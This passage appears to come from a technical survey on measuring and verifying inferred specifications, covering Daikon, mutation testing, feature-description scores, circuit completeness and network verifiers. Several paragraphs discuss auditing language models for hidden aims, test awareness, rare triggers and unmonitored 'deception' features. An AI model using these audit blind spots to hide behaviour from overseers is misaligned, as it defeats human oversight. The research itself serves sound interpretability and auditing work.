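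These results come from a small model and a small set of training texts. Claims from the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were true more often, at 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for names and 24% for details. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than either Qwen autoencoder's, so a higher score does not imply truer descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already reported several relevant tests in the paper that introduced the method. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score is at least somewhat sensitive to truth. But the effect was noisy, and false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the topic. The test also covered only claims about the text, not claims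 about what the model was doing with it.

The stronger defence is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and test them in other ways instead of relying on the score. One description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activity. About half the time, Claude changed its rhyme to match.

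Some descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was in a test, even when it had not said so. As a control with little to find, the researchers also ran the method on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 actual evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. When the researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to be more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell. Šekrst and Geld accept that some part of the model's activity distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But that activity might reflect only how artificial a prompt looks, which would produce the same differences in the rate.

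In one test the researchers knew the answer, because they used a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Agents equipped with the method identified the aim more often than agents without it. Šekrst and Geld object that a model in public use has no planted aim to check against, and that auditors would most like the method to find hidden aims. They propose that each description separate the part that identifies the activity from the part that explains its role. An auditor could then edit the explanation and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction does not change, the score does not support that explanation. If it does change, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activity, as in the experiment with the rhyme, and see whether the model behaves as the edited explanation predicts.

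## Measurements of what an inferred description leaves out

A specification can consist entirely of true statements and still omit most of what a program does. The inference tool may have been given too few runs, it may have failed to report an important property, or it may have reported a true statement that is too weak to exclude wrong behaviour. Each of these problems needs its own measurement, because more runs won't help a tool that has no template for an important property, and a list that includes every property may still define each one too loosely to reveal a fault.

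### When a log has enough traces

A tool that mines state machines needs a log, which is a collection of traces, and every extra trace takes time. In *The confidence in our k-Tails* (2014), Cohen and Maoz call a log k-complete if no further trace from the same system would change the machine that k-tails builds from it. They estimate the probability that a log is k-complete, because checking directly would require knowing every possible trace. In *Have we seen enough traces?* (2015), they applied the idea to three mining algorithms, including k-tails, and evaluated it on 24 models from nine sources.

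*Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees* (Busany and Maoz, 2016) gives a rule for when to stop reading a log. In its version of k-tails, the inferred machine depends only on which sequences of k consecutive events occur in the log. The tool reads traces in random order and counts how many in a row contain no new sequence. When the count reaches 73, the tool stops with 95% confidence that the next trace has less than a 5% chance of containing a new sequence. For 99% confidence, the count must reach 130.

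They tested the rule on logs of 25,000 traces generated from four models of real systems. At the 95% setting, the tool stopped at an acceptable point in 92% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. At a laxer setting, it should have succeeded 85% of the time, but it did so in only 54% of trials on one model and 31% on another. This is probably because the count restarts after every new sequence, and each restart gives the tool another chance to stop too early.

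The number of traces needed also depends on how much detail the tool records, so a log that is complete for a coarse description can be far from complete for a finer one. One of the four logs contained 500 distinct sequences at k = 1, 8,774 at k = 2 and 99,259 at k = 3. At k = 3, two-thirds of the traces still contained something new, and the tool read the whole log without reaching its target.

### What n clean runs establish

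The same reasoning gives a simple bound for a single inferred statement. Suppose the statement is false on a share p of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row show no violation is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty experiments of that size would produce no violation. The formula gives 60 clean traces for Busany and Maoz's 5% target, but they require 73 because they use a more cautious interval.

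Here n must be the number of independent runs. The 1,107 loop passes that misled an early version of Daikon covered only 100 arrays, so the bound for the arrays' contents was 3%, not 0.3%. A thousand tokens from one article are much weaker evidence about a feature than a thousand tokens from different articles.

For the bound to apply, the engineer must also test the statement on runs that the tool did not use to choose it. Among thousands of false candidates, some will hold on all n runs by luck.

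Even a correct calculation applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the violation rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests, and the bound becomes 3c/n. With 3,000 clean runs and c = 10, the bound is 1%. But if some kind of input occurs in use and never in the tests, no c is large enough. The tests for `Increment` in Metrics.Net never called it twice on one counter. A million more tests of the same kind would have reduced the calculated bound to 0.0003%, but the statement that the counter starts at 0 would still fail nearly every time `Increment` was called a second time on the same counter. Busany and Maoz warn against using their method unmodified to judge test suites, because engineers choose tests by a strategy and not at random from real use.

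A rare trigger causes a similar problem even when the source of the inputs stays the same. Suppose a description is accurate except when a text contains a particular phrase, which occurs in one text in ten million. A test on 30,000 texts has a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. If the test finds no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is one in 10,000, which is correct but a thousand times too high to rule out the trigger. Ruling it out would take about 30 million texts. But anyone who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, which raises the violation rate to 100%.

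### Keeping the tests that change the specification

Since the number of runs matters less than their variety, an engineer needs a way to recognise a useful test. Harder, Mellen and Ernst, in *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction*, keep a test only if it changes the specification that Daikon infers, and stop after a fixed number of rejections in a row. Their example is a procedure that returns the absolute value of x, with a limit of three rejections:

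| Test input | Inferred precondition | Inferred postconditions | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x = 5 | result = x | Yes |
| 1 | x ≥ 1 | result = x | Yes |
| 4 | same | same | No |
| −1 | x ≥ −1 | if x ≥ 1, result = x; if x = −1, result = −x; result ≥ 1 | Yes |
| −6 | none | if x ≥ 1, result = x; if x ≤ −1, result = −x; result ≥ 1 | Yes |
| −3 | same | same | No |
| 0 | none | if x ≥ 0, result = x; if x ≤ 0, result = −x; result ≥ 0 | Yes |
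| 7, −8, 3 | same | same | No |

Five tests are enough here to produce a specification that fixes the output for every input, but the order of the tests was lucky. If the candidates had arrived as 5, 1, 4, 7, 3, the process would have stopped after rejecting the last three, with the precondition x ≥ 1 and before trying any negative numbers. Three rejections are weak evidence, since they rule out only that more than 63% of candidate tests would change the specification.

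Harder and colleagues required 50 rejections in their experiments. On eight C programs with known faults, the resulting suites averaged 19 tests and detected 50% of the faults. Suites that covered every branch averaged 29 tests and detected 49%. When the researchers adjusted for suite size, the two methods were almost equal, but they detected different faults. Of the 163 faults, the new method was better at detecting 65 and branch coverage at 33, with no clear difference on the rest. The new method's advantage came from faults that change a value without changing the program's branches. The two methods combined did better than either alone.

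The rule assumes that a specification inferred from more tests is better, which Harder and colleagues acknowledge may be false. The rule is also limited by Daikon's templates. If a test breaks a property that has no template, Daikon's output doesn't change, so the process rejects the test.

### Comparison with a written list of properties

To count the properties a tool missed, researchers need a list of the program's properties from another source. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, built a banking program of about 1,500 lines and wrote its specification by hand. They then ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests. The weakest combination ran 14% of the program's instructions and gave a recall of 20.5%, while the strongest ran 91% and gave 97.9%. Precision stayed between 27% and 32% across all nine.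 Running more of the code gave Daikon more procedures to describe, and its correct and incorrect statements increased in roughly the same proportion.

The incorrect statements, such as that the amount is always 200, 100 or 50, came largely from fixed values in the tests. Daikon also never reported that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited, although it has a template for that. Recall can be high despite such an omission because it counts every property equally. Daikon could not express the rule for withdrawals, which combines a valid user, an open session, an existing and open account, a positive amount and sufficient funds.

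Recall also depends on who wrote the list. Daikon found some correct properties that the researchers had not thought of. When Chircop and colleagues added these to the list, recall for the strongest suite fell from 97.9% to 77.7%, because other runs had found properties that the run with this suite had missed. Recall fell even though the share of correct statements from that run rose slightly.

Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, compared contracts that programmers had written for their own purposes with contracts inferred by Daikon. Contracts are preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which Eiffel programmers commonly write in the code itself. The study covered 25 classes, from widely used libraries to student work, and over 19,500 inferred clauses. About a third of the inferred clauses were incorrect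 or irrelevant. The rest outnumbered the programmers' clauses by about five to one, but included only about 60% of what the programmers had written.

For example, if programmers had written 100 clauses, Daikon would have printed about 750, of which 500 were relevant, but it would have missed 40 of the programmers' 100. The tool would score higher than the programmers on a count of relevant clauses, whether the 40 it missed were trivial or described the class's main purpose. The programmers' own contracts were incomplete and occasionally wrong, so Polikarpova and colleagues recommend using inferred clauses to strengthen contracts, not to replace them.

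*Inferring Better Contracts*, a follow-up from the same group (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011), reports that inferred contracts tend to be simple assertions that programmers already find easy to write, which suggests that tools tend to miss more complex clauses. The group's own tool starts from the programmers' simple contracts and builds more complex ones, such as statements about every item in a list. Wei and colleagues report that it inferred 75% of the complete contracts for a library of lists, stacks, queues and hash tables. They could calculate this percentage because computer scientists agree on what a queue should do, but a language model's features have no reference specification to measure against.

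### True statements that a faulty program satisfies

A list may mention the right property and state it too weakly. Consider a procedure, `getMax`, that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, and this assertion about its result:

`max >= a && max >= b`

The assertion is true of the correct program. But suppose a fault makes the procedure return −a when a is the larger number. With a = −1 and b = −110, the faulty version returns 1 instead of −1. The assertion still holds because 1 is greater than both inputs. A stronger version also requires the result to equal a or b, which excludes this fault.

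The example comes from *OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018), which describes a tool for finding weak and false assertions in Java programs. The faulty copy of `getMax` is called a mutant. OASIs generates many mutants and looks for a test in which a mutant changes the value of some variable but no assertion changes from true to false. Each such test is evidence of a missed fault, and the tool reports which variable changed, so the developer knows which change the assertions did not detect.

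Much like iDiscovery, OASIs searches for false alarms by looking for inputs that make an assertion fail. For a procedure that computes x − y and the assertion that the result never equals x, it found the inputs x = 1057 and y = 0. A developer must then decide whether the assertion or the program is wrong.

The developer corrects the assertion and runs the tool again until it finds nothing more, usually after one to three rounds. Jahangirova and colleagues found that this process raised the mutation score, the share of mutants that the assertions detect, by 48.6% on average. The gain was 86% for programs that started with no assertions, 42% for those that started with Daikon's invariants and 20% for those that started with hand-written ones. The process also exposed four real bugs in a widely used mathematics library. However, the lead researcher, who knew the tool well, acted as the developer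 in these experiments.

A mutation score measures an assertion's strength only against the faults someone chose to insert. These are usually small, such as a changed sign or a deleted line, and an assertion that detects all of them may still miss a fault in the design. But computing the score requires only some behaviour that ought to be excluded, not the list of correct properties required for recall. For a neural network, such behaviour is easier to produce than a full specification.

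### Separate scores for descriptions of features

A single score for a feature's description can hide which part of the feature's behaviour it omits. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the description, and the experimenters compare the feature's activation on these with its activation on random texts. If q is the share of pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation, the score is

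|2q − 1|

so 90% of pairs gives 0.8 and a coin toss gives 0. Responsiveness uses the same formula but takes natural texts, which a language model has sorted into those that clearly express the concept and those that do not. Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept. It is low if the feature also activates strongly on something the description omits.

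The remaining score, faithfulness, measures the feature's effect on the model's output. The experimenters multiply the feature's activity by several factors while the model writes, and record how often the concept appears. If it appears in 10% of texts with the feature switched off and in 25% at the most effective setting, the score is (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.17.

One feature in the study activates on the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under his belt", but its description was just "belt". A language model asked to write about belts will probably write about clothing, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. Measuring only purity would not have shown that the description leaves out the rest of the phrase.

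The table gives average scores for descriptions that Puri and colleagues generated for the model Gemma 2 2B, using the same method for neurons and for the features of two autoencoders:

| Component | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, smaller autoencoder (16,000) | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, larger autoencoder (65,000) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

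The larger autoencoder did worse on every score. Puri and colleagues suggest that it divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder for a language model to describe exactly. They also took other researchers' descriptions for Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity, so selecting by simulation score did not remove descriptions that omit a second meaning.

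The low faithfulness scores are harder to interpret, because Puri and colleagues generated these descriptions from activating texts, not from effects on the output. The score also works poorly for components that suppress a concept, because most concepts are rare in a model's ordinary output and such a component has little to remove.

### Missing parts of a circuit

Researchers can test a circuit for omissions by disabling parts of the model. In their study of GPT-2, Wang and colleagues compared the circuit, C, with the whole model, M. They measured performance as F, the average margin by which the score for the right name exceeds the score for the wrong one. A circuit is complete, by their definition, if

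|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every set K of the circuit's own parts. The circuit must match the model when both are intact and also when both have suffered the same damage.

Disabling components can reveal a path that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical paths, either of which can produce a margin of 3, and a researcher's circuit includes only one. The circuit performs as well as the model, but if the researcher disables that path in both, the circuit's margin falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that copy the name in GPT-2, the margin fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

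Their circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million possible sets K. They tried ten random sets, each functional group of heads, and ten sets built by a search that added one head at a time to maximize the difference. The random sets and functional groups gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The search found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin, and similarly large ones for a simpler circuit without the backup heads. The circuit therefore failed the completeness test in the worst cases, and those cases did not show it to be more complete than the simpler one. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) also treats completeness as hard to evaluate in practice, since a part may affect the behaviour only after other parts are removed.

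Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* why the usual search methods miss backups. Most methods run the model normally, corrupt one connection at a time, and keep the connections whose corruption changes the output. If a component can work with either of two inputs (an OR gate), corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. The opposite procedure starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. It finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either is enough. But it misses the inputs of a component that needs both (an AND gate), because restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two procedures.

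They also test completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking that the task fails, because a few sampled sets K may give a misleading answer. On three tasks with GPT-2, removing circuits found by the combined method did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, although both kinds of circuit performed the tasks about equally well.

The removal test takes much less computation, but a circuit can pass it with parts missing. Removing one input of an AND gate is enough to break the task, so a circuit that lists only that input passes. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that passes needs only one connection from each AND gate. Such a circuit could not perform the task on its own, so the removal test makes sense only alongside a test of faithfulness.

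An inferred description can also leave out behavior because of the prompts used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of each of four tasks, varying the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Of the 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on both versions in only 43, only one circuit transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. For example, the model Qwen2.5-7B read a list of objects in boxes and had to name the object in a particular box. A circuit found with questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

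Mixing the versions does not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic with the task about boxes, they found one circuit that worked well on both, although the circuit for each task alone was nearly useless on the other. Most of the combined circuit's connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only its high score could have mistaken two mechanisms for one. To address this, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter to each, then find a circuit for each group.

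Gao and Gao found that a circuit omitted some heads because they work against it. Keeping only the circuit's heads reduced the margin for the right answer from 0.55 to 0.27, while keeping only random heads from the same layers reduced it to about −0.10. But disabling the omitted heads in the later layers raised the margin, because on balance those heads suppress the right answer. A circuit without them may outperform the model, and it would be a poor guide to when the model suppresses an answer.

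### One label for 101 features

A description may fit a feature well and still fail to distinguish it from others. The 722 features that McCann re-examined had only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with another. The 101 features labeled "plural nouns" came from two models and many layers, so they cannot all be the same component.

McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one feature from 722 takes

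log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits

If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. For "plural nouns", which 101 features share, this is log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. Averaged over all 722 features, the remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes 101/722 × 6.66 = 0.93 bits, about a third of that average. Finding a feature without labels takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits, so the labels provide 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what is needed.

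The figures come from one collection, and its stated sizes are inconsistent, since 470 and 277 features with one duplicate would make 746, not 722. The collection concentrates on grammar, which makes repeated labels more likely. McCann expects descriptions written by language models to repeat even more often but has not measured this. Repeated labels are not always a fault, because a model may carry the same information through several layers.

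A detection score, however high, cannot reveal the problem, because two features that activate on the same test texts and have the same description must get the same score. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead. For a feature f, the experimenter finds the features whose activating texts overlap most with those of f. For each such neighbour g, they collect pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. A judge reads the description of f and estimates how likely each text is to activate f. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text that activates f.

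Suppose f activates on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in biology. The description "plural nouns" fits "the roots of the equations" and "the roots of the plants" equally well, so the judge can only guess and the score is about 0.5. The description "plural nouns in algebra" should raise the score to nearly 1.

The neighbours have the same role as mutants. A mutant is a program that differs slightly from the original, and a specification that is true of both is too weak to distinguish them. In the same way, a description that fits both f and g is too weak to identify f. Both tests require the description to exclude something specific, whereas the near misses discussed earlier are texts chosen for their similarity without regard to any other feature. An engineer can make as many mutants as needed, but the experimenter has to use whatever neighbours the autoencoder provides, so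 if f has no close neighbours, even a vague description will get a high score.

McCann has defined the score but not yet tried it. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, it would take about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. A proposal that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, so "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score. This correction is crude because it would penalise an accurate label severely and would not count labels that differ only in wording, such as "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural", as the same.

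When a hundred components share a label, an auditor cannot tell which one a claim such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature here" refers to. If a model had several features labeled "deception", disabling or monitoring only one would miss the others.

### Activity that has no description

All of these scores cover only components that somebody has chosen to describe, so an average over a thousand described features is the same whether the model has a thousand features or a million. Software engineers partly solve this problem with coverage tools, which can list the lines of code that never ran. An auditor can likewise list the neurons, heads or features that have no description, or only a low-scoring one, and report their number beside the average.

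No such list exists for activity that lies outside the features altogether. An autoencoder reproduces a model's activity only approximately, so the full equation is

h = b + Dz + e

where e is whatever the features fail to capture. Even a perfect description of every column of D would contain no information about e. The omission can be large in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits made of autoencoder features for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. In Gemma 2 2B, those circuits recovered only 7% and 23% of the model's behaviour, and the study concludes for the weaker one that it would need many more features. Some of what is missing may lie in other features, and some in e.

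Auditors can measure the size of e, but a small e may still contain something important. Suppose a signal is as strong as the rest of the model's activity but occurs in only one text in 10,000. It contributes about 0.01% of the total squared size of the activity, so an autoencoder could miss it completely and still account for up to 99.99% of the total. If none of the test texts produce the signal, every score in this section could be perfect even though no one has described the signal.

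## Proofs of inferred statements and what they establish

An auditor who tests a model will miss any behaviour that the test inputs don't trigger. A proof can rule out such behaviour because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. But a prover needs precise statements to work on, and writing them is tedious. An engineer can therefore use one tool to guess properties from a program's runs and a second tool to check these guesses, which may be false, against the code.

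### Daikon and a static checker

Nimmer and Ernst tested this division of labour by giving Daikon's output to ESC/Java, a static checker that searches Java programs for run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array. ESC/Java examines one procedure at a time. It assumes that the procedure's precondition holds and that any procedures called within it behave as specified. At each call, it checks the called procedure's precondition. In a program without specifications, it can assume little, so it warns about many errors that could never occur.

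For the array-based stack, Daikon supplied 25 invariants, and the system inserted them into the program as annotations, which are comments in a format that the checker, ESC/Java, can read. The system also used a rule of thumb to add two annotations about the array. ESC/Java had given many warnings about the original program. With the annotations, it gave none and proved that the code meets the inferred specification.

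The invariants help prove that `topAndPop`, which removes and returns the top item, never reads outside the array. If the stack is empty, the procedure returns null. Otherwise it reads the slot at `topOfStack`, clears it and lowers `topOfStack` by one. According to the invariants, `topOfStack` lies between -1 and the array length minus one, and it can't be -1 when the stack isn't empty, so the slot exists. Lowering `topOfStack` by one leaves it at -1 or above, so the invariants still hold at the end. If every other procedure also preserves them, they hold after any sequence of calls.

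ESC/Java also proved that no item stored in the stack is null, although this was true only of the tests. The proof can succeed only if the procedure that adds an item has a precondition that excludes nulls, and Daikon would infer that precondition from the same tests. A property that is true only of the tests can therefore be verified because the proof assumes that callers never add nulls. An engineer has to check the code that calls the stack to find out whether that assumption is true.

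Nimmer and Ernst ran the system on 11 programs: three from a textbook, seven from a programming course at MIT, and one from Java's standard library. They edited the annotations until ESC/Java could prove that no run-time errors would occur, making as few changes as possible. The table gives the totals and the figures for five of the programs. Line counts exclude comments and blank lines.

| Program | Lines | Verified | Unverified | Missing | Precision | Recall |
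|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Queue | 56 | 42 | 0 | 13 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Sets of street numbers | 201 | 22 | 7 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Polynomials | 498 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Driving directions | 1,031 | 145 | 3 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| All 11 programs | 2,449 | 530 | 24 | 55 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Most of the 24 unverified invariants were true. For example, the polynomial program never stores a coefficient of zero, so Daikon correctly reported that the procedure for looking up a coefficient never returns zero. ESC/Java could not prove this because its annotations cannot refer to the contents of a Java collection.

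Daikon could not have found most of the missing invariants. The queue wraps round to the start of its array when it reaches the end, so which slots are unused depends on whether the front lies before or after the back. Daikon had no template for such a complicated condition.

### What a failed proof reveals about the tests

*Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) explains that when ESC/Java cannot prove an invariant, the invariant may be true but too hard for the checker to prove, true only in the setting where the program always runs, or an accident of the tests. An accidental invariant shows which test is missing. For example, the original tests for dividing polynomials used many positive coefficients, but every negative one had a numerator of -1. Daikon reported this pattern, ESC/Java failed to prove it, and the researchers added other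 negative numbers to the tests.

Other unproved invariants showed that no test had filled the stack or made the queue wrap around. Some were less useful, such as one Daikon reported for a program that divides numbers into sets, which said that the second-to-last element never points to the last one. A test could refute this, but Nimmer and Ernst doubted that the test would have any other value. Failed proofs also exposed at least two bugs in Daikon, both copying errors by its programmers.

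In 2001, the researchers found extending the tests "time-consuming and tedious". A year later they reported that nearly every extension took less than half an hour, although the largest program took three hours. Reading Daikon's output made the work much easier.

System tests of whole programs tended to produce good invariants immediately. Unit tests of single parts did worse, even though programmers write them to cover unusual cases. Nimmer and Ernst give two reasons. Unit tests concentrate on boundary values, so the values they produce differ from those in ordinary use and skew Daikon's test for coincidence. They also make few calls, often only three or four to each procedure.

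The stack's original tests made 72 calls and ran 60% of its statements. The extended tests made about 1,000 calls but ran only 64%, so the improvement came mainly from repetition and variety. Of the three programs that began with system tests, one needed no additions and another needed only one extra line. Three programs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible for any tool that relies on frequencies.

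Daikon's output also led the researchers to a fault in `Vector`, a widely used Java class for arrays that can grow. Its `toString` procedure, which converts the contents to text, failed if any element was null. Their original tests covered all the code without triggering the failure. Daikon then reported that no element was ever null when `toString` started, which pointed to the case the tests had left out. A later version of Java corrected the fault.

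### Why the results looked so good

A precision of 0.96 is far higher than Arvan and colleagues found with human reviewers, who judged 76% of a sample of Daikon's invariants from large Java projects to be false. Both figures could still be right. The largest program in the 2002 study had about a thousand lines, and Nimmer and Ernst had improved most of the test suites, partly by reading Daikon's output. A precondition that the reviewers would call false can also count as verified if the checker finds no call that breaks it.

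The figures cover only invariants that ESC/Java's language can express. In the 2001 study, this excluded 62 of the 144 invariants for the program that divides numbers into sets. The researchers also excluded redundant invariants, which lowered the figures because nearly all of those were provable.

ESC/Java is unsound. It ignores arithmetic overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the space reserved for it, and it assumes that a loop runs at most once, so it could miss an error that occurs only on a loop's tenth pass. "Verified" here means that ESC/Java found no violation under these simplifications. Nimmer and Ernst consider ESC/Java a good approximation to a sound checker and argue that nearly every program verification has an unsound step somewhere, sometimes when a person builds the model.

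### Houdini

Daikon depends on a test suite, but a tool can also guess annotations from the program's text. *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that guesses thousands of simple properties, such as that a variable is never null or that one number never exceeds another. The tool then runs the ESC/Java checker, deletes every guess the checker refutes, and repeats until a run refutes nothing.

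Houdini has to run ESC/Java more than once because ESC/Java relies on some guesses when it checks others. Suppose a program passes a string that may be null to procedure `f`, which passes it on to procedure `g`. Houdini starts with one guess that `f` never receives a null and another that `g` never does. In the first round, ESC/Java refutes the guess about `f` but accepts the guess about `g`, because it still assumes that `f` received a non-null string. Houdini then removes the refuted guess, so ESC/Java refutes the guess about `g` in the second round. ESC/Java refutes nothing in the third round, and Houdini stops.

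The process must end because the list of guesses is finite and every round except the last shortens it. Flanagan and Leino also state that the result is the unique largest set of guesses that ESC/Java accepts. If ESC/Java can prove a set of guesses by assuming only that set, it can assume the whole set in every round, perhaps along with other guesses. As long as extra assumptions never make a proof fail, ESC/Java never refutes any guess in the set, so the whole set survives.

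On a program of 36,000 lines, Houdini made 25,703 guesses, and 31% survived. Many survivors were trivial, such as that an array's length is at least -1, but together the surviving guesses reduced ESC/Java's warnings from 3,615 to 774. Inspectors spent nine hours on a hundred of the remaining warnings and found three real errors. Houdini's run took 62 hours, although Flanagan and Leino wanted a tool that could finish overnight.

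Many of the false alarms arose because Houdini had not guessed a property that the proof needed. For instance, it never guesses statements containing "or". When a necessary statement is missing, ESC/Java may refute many true ones that depend on it. Nimmer and Ernst suggest giving Houdini the output of Daikon, which can express more kinds of statements and has already eliminated many false candidates. Flanagan and Leino had built a similar prototype, which ran the program first and discarded every guess that a run violated.

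Users also need to know why a guess was removed. Flanagan and Leino found that the most important part of Houdini's display was the list of refuted guesses, each linked to the line of code that refuted it. *ExplainHoudini* (Lahiri and Vanegue, 2010) addresses this problem for old programs with thousands of procedures and long chains of calls.

Libraries pose a different problem because Houdini may have to make assumptions about code it cannot check. If it guessed both that a library procedure returns a negative number and that the procedure returns zero or more, nothing would refute either guess. ESC/Java would then conclude that the procedure never returns and would not check the code after the call. Houdini therefore makes only consistent guesses about libraries, but these can still be false and may hide real errors.

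### Activation patterns as specifications

A network verifier is the counterpart of a static checker. It takes a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we fix which neurons pass on their values and which output zero, the network is a linear formula that a solver can handle. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so exact verification soon becomes too slow as networks grow, and verifiers often compute approximate bounds instead.

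Most such proofs establish that the network's answer stays the same within a small neighbourhood of one reference image, where each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that these neighbourhoods are too small to include new data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the largest neighbourhoods used in an annual verification competition contained none of the test images.

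Geng and colleagues define the region by an activation pattern, which marks each neuron as on, off, or free to be either. With four neurons, the pattern (on, off, free, free) covers every input that turns the first neuron on and the second off. For each label, a tool finds neurons that are nearly always in the same state on examples with that label. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this pattern receives the label. The tool widens the region by freeing one neuron at a time, leaving it free if the proof still succeeds.

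For a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 neurons, this reduced the pattern for one label from 102 neurons to 31. The pattern then covered 95% of that label's test cases, up from 81%. For an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the pattern for the digit 0 shrank from 751 neurons to 480, and its coverage rose from 72% to 99%. That took 751 calls to the verifier. Freeing neurons in random batches took only 33 calls, but it left 532 neurons in the pattern and covered 93%. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, using 8,192 of its neurons, but they could not prove anything about those patterns with the verifiers available in 2024.

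These patterns resemble the rules that Gopinath and colleagues infer, in which conditions on neurons imply a property of the output. Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering every example of a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the class. But the proof establishes only that the network answers "0" whenever the pattern occurs, so it would also guarantee the wrong answer for a badly written 6 that produced the same pattern.

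### Specifications from data and from older algorithms

A verifier needs a specification from outside the network to prove that the network's answers are right. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) infers one from labelled data. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes, each defined by a range of values for every input variable, so that the correct outputs within a box are similar. Each box then becomes a rule that any input in the box should produce an output within a certain range.

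Each rule has a guarantee, but a statistical one. If â is a rule's accuracy on N independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true accuracy is at least

â − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. Jin and colleagues tested the guarantees on new data for four tasks, and all of AutoSpec's rules passed. But in one of the tasks, aiming 5G radio beams, the rules' precision was only 43%.

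The two results are compatible because the accuracy counts every example outside a rule's box as correct. Suppose a box contains 10 of the 50,000 examples and the rule is wrong about six of those 10. Its accuracy is 99.99%, and the guarantee puts the true accuracy above 99.4%, although the rule is usually wrong where it applies. The formula also requires the rule to be chosen independently of the data, but AutoSpec calculates the guarantee on the same data it used to produce the rule.

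Jin and colleagues then used a verifier to check a small network against the rules. The network had layers of 4, 10, 5 and 1 neurons, and predicted the speed of a mobile connection from its recent speeds. The verifier found a case in which the speed had risen steadily but the network predicted a large fall. Breaking a rule is only weak evidence that a prediction is wrong, because 28% of the labelled examples that the rules covered in this task also violated them.

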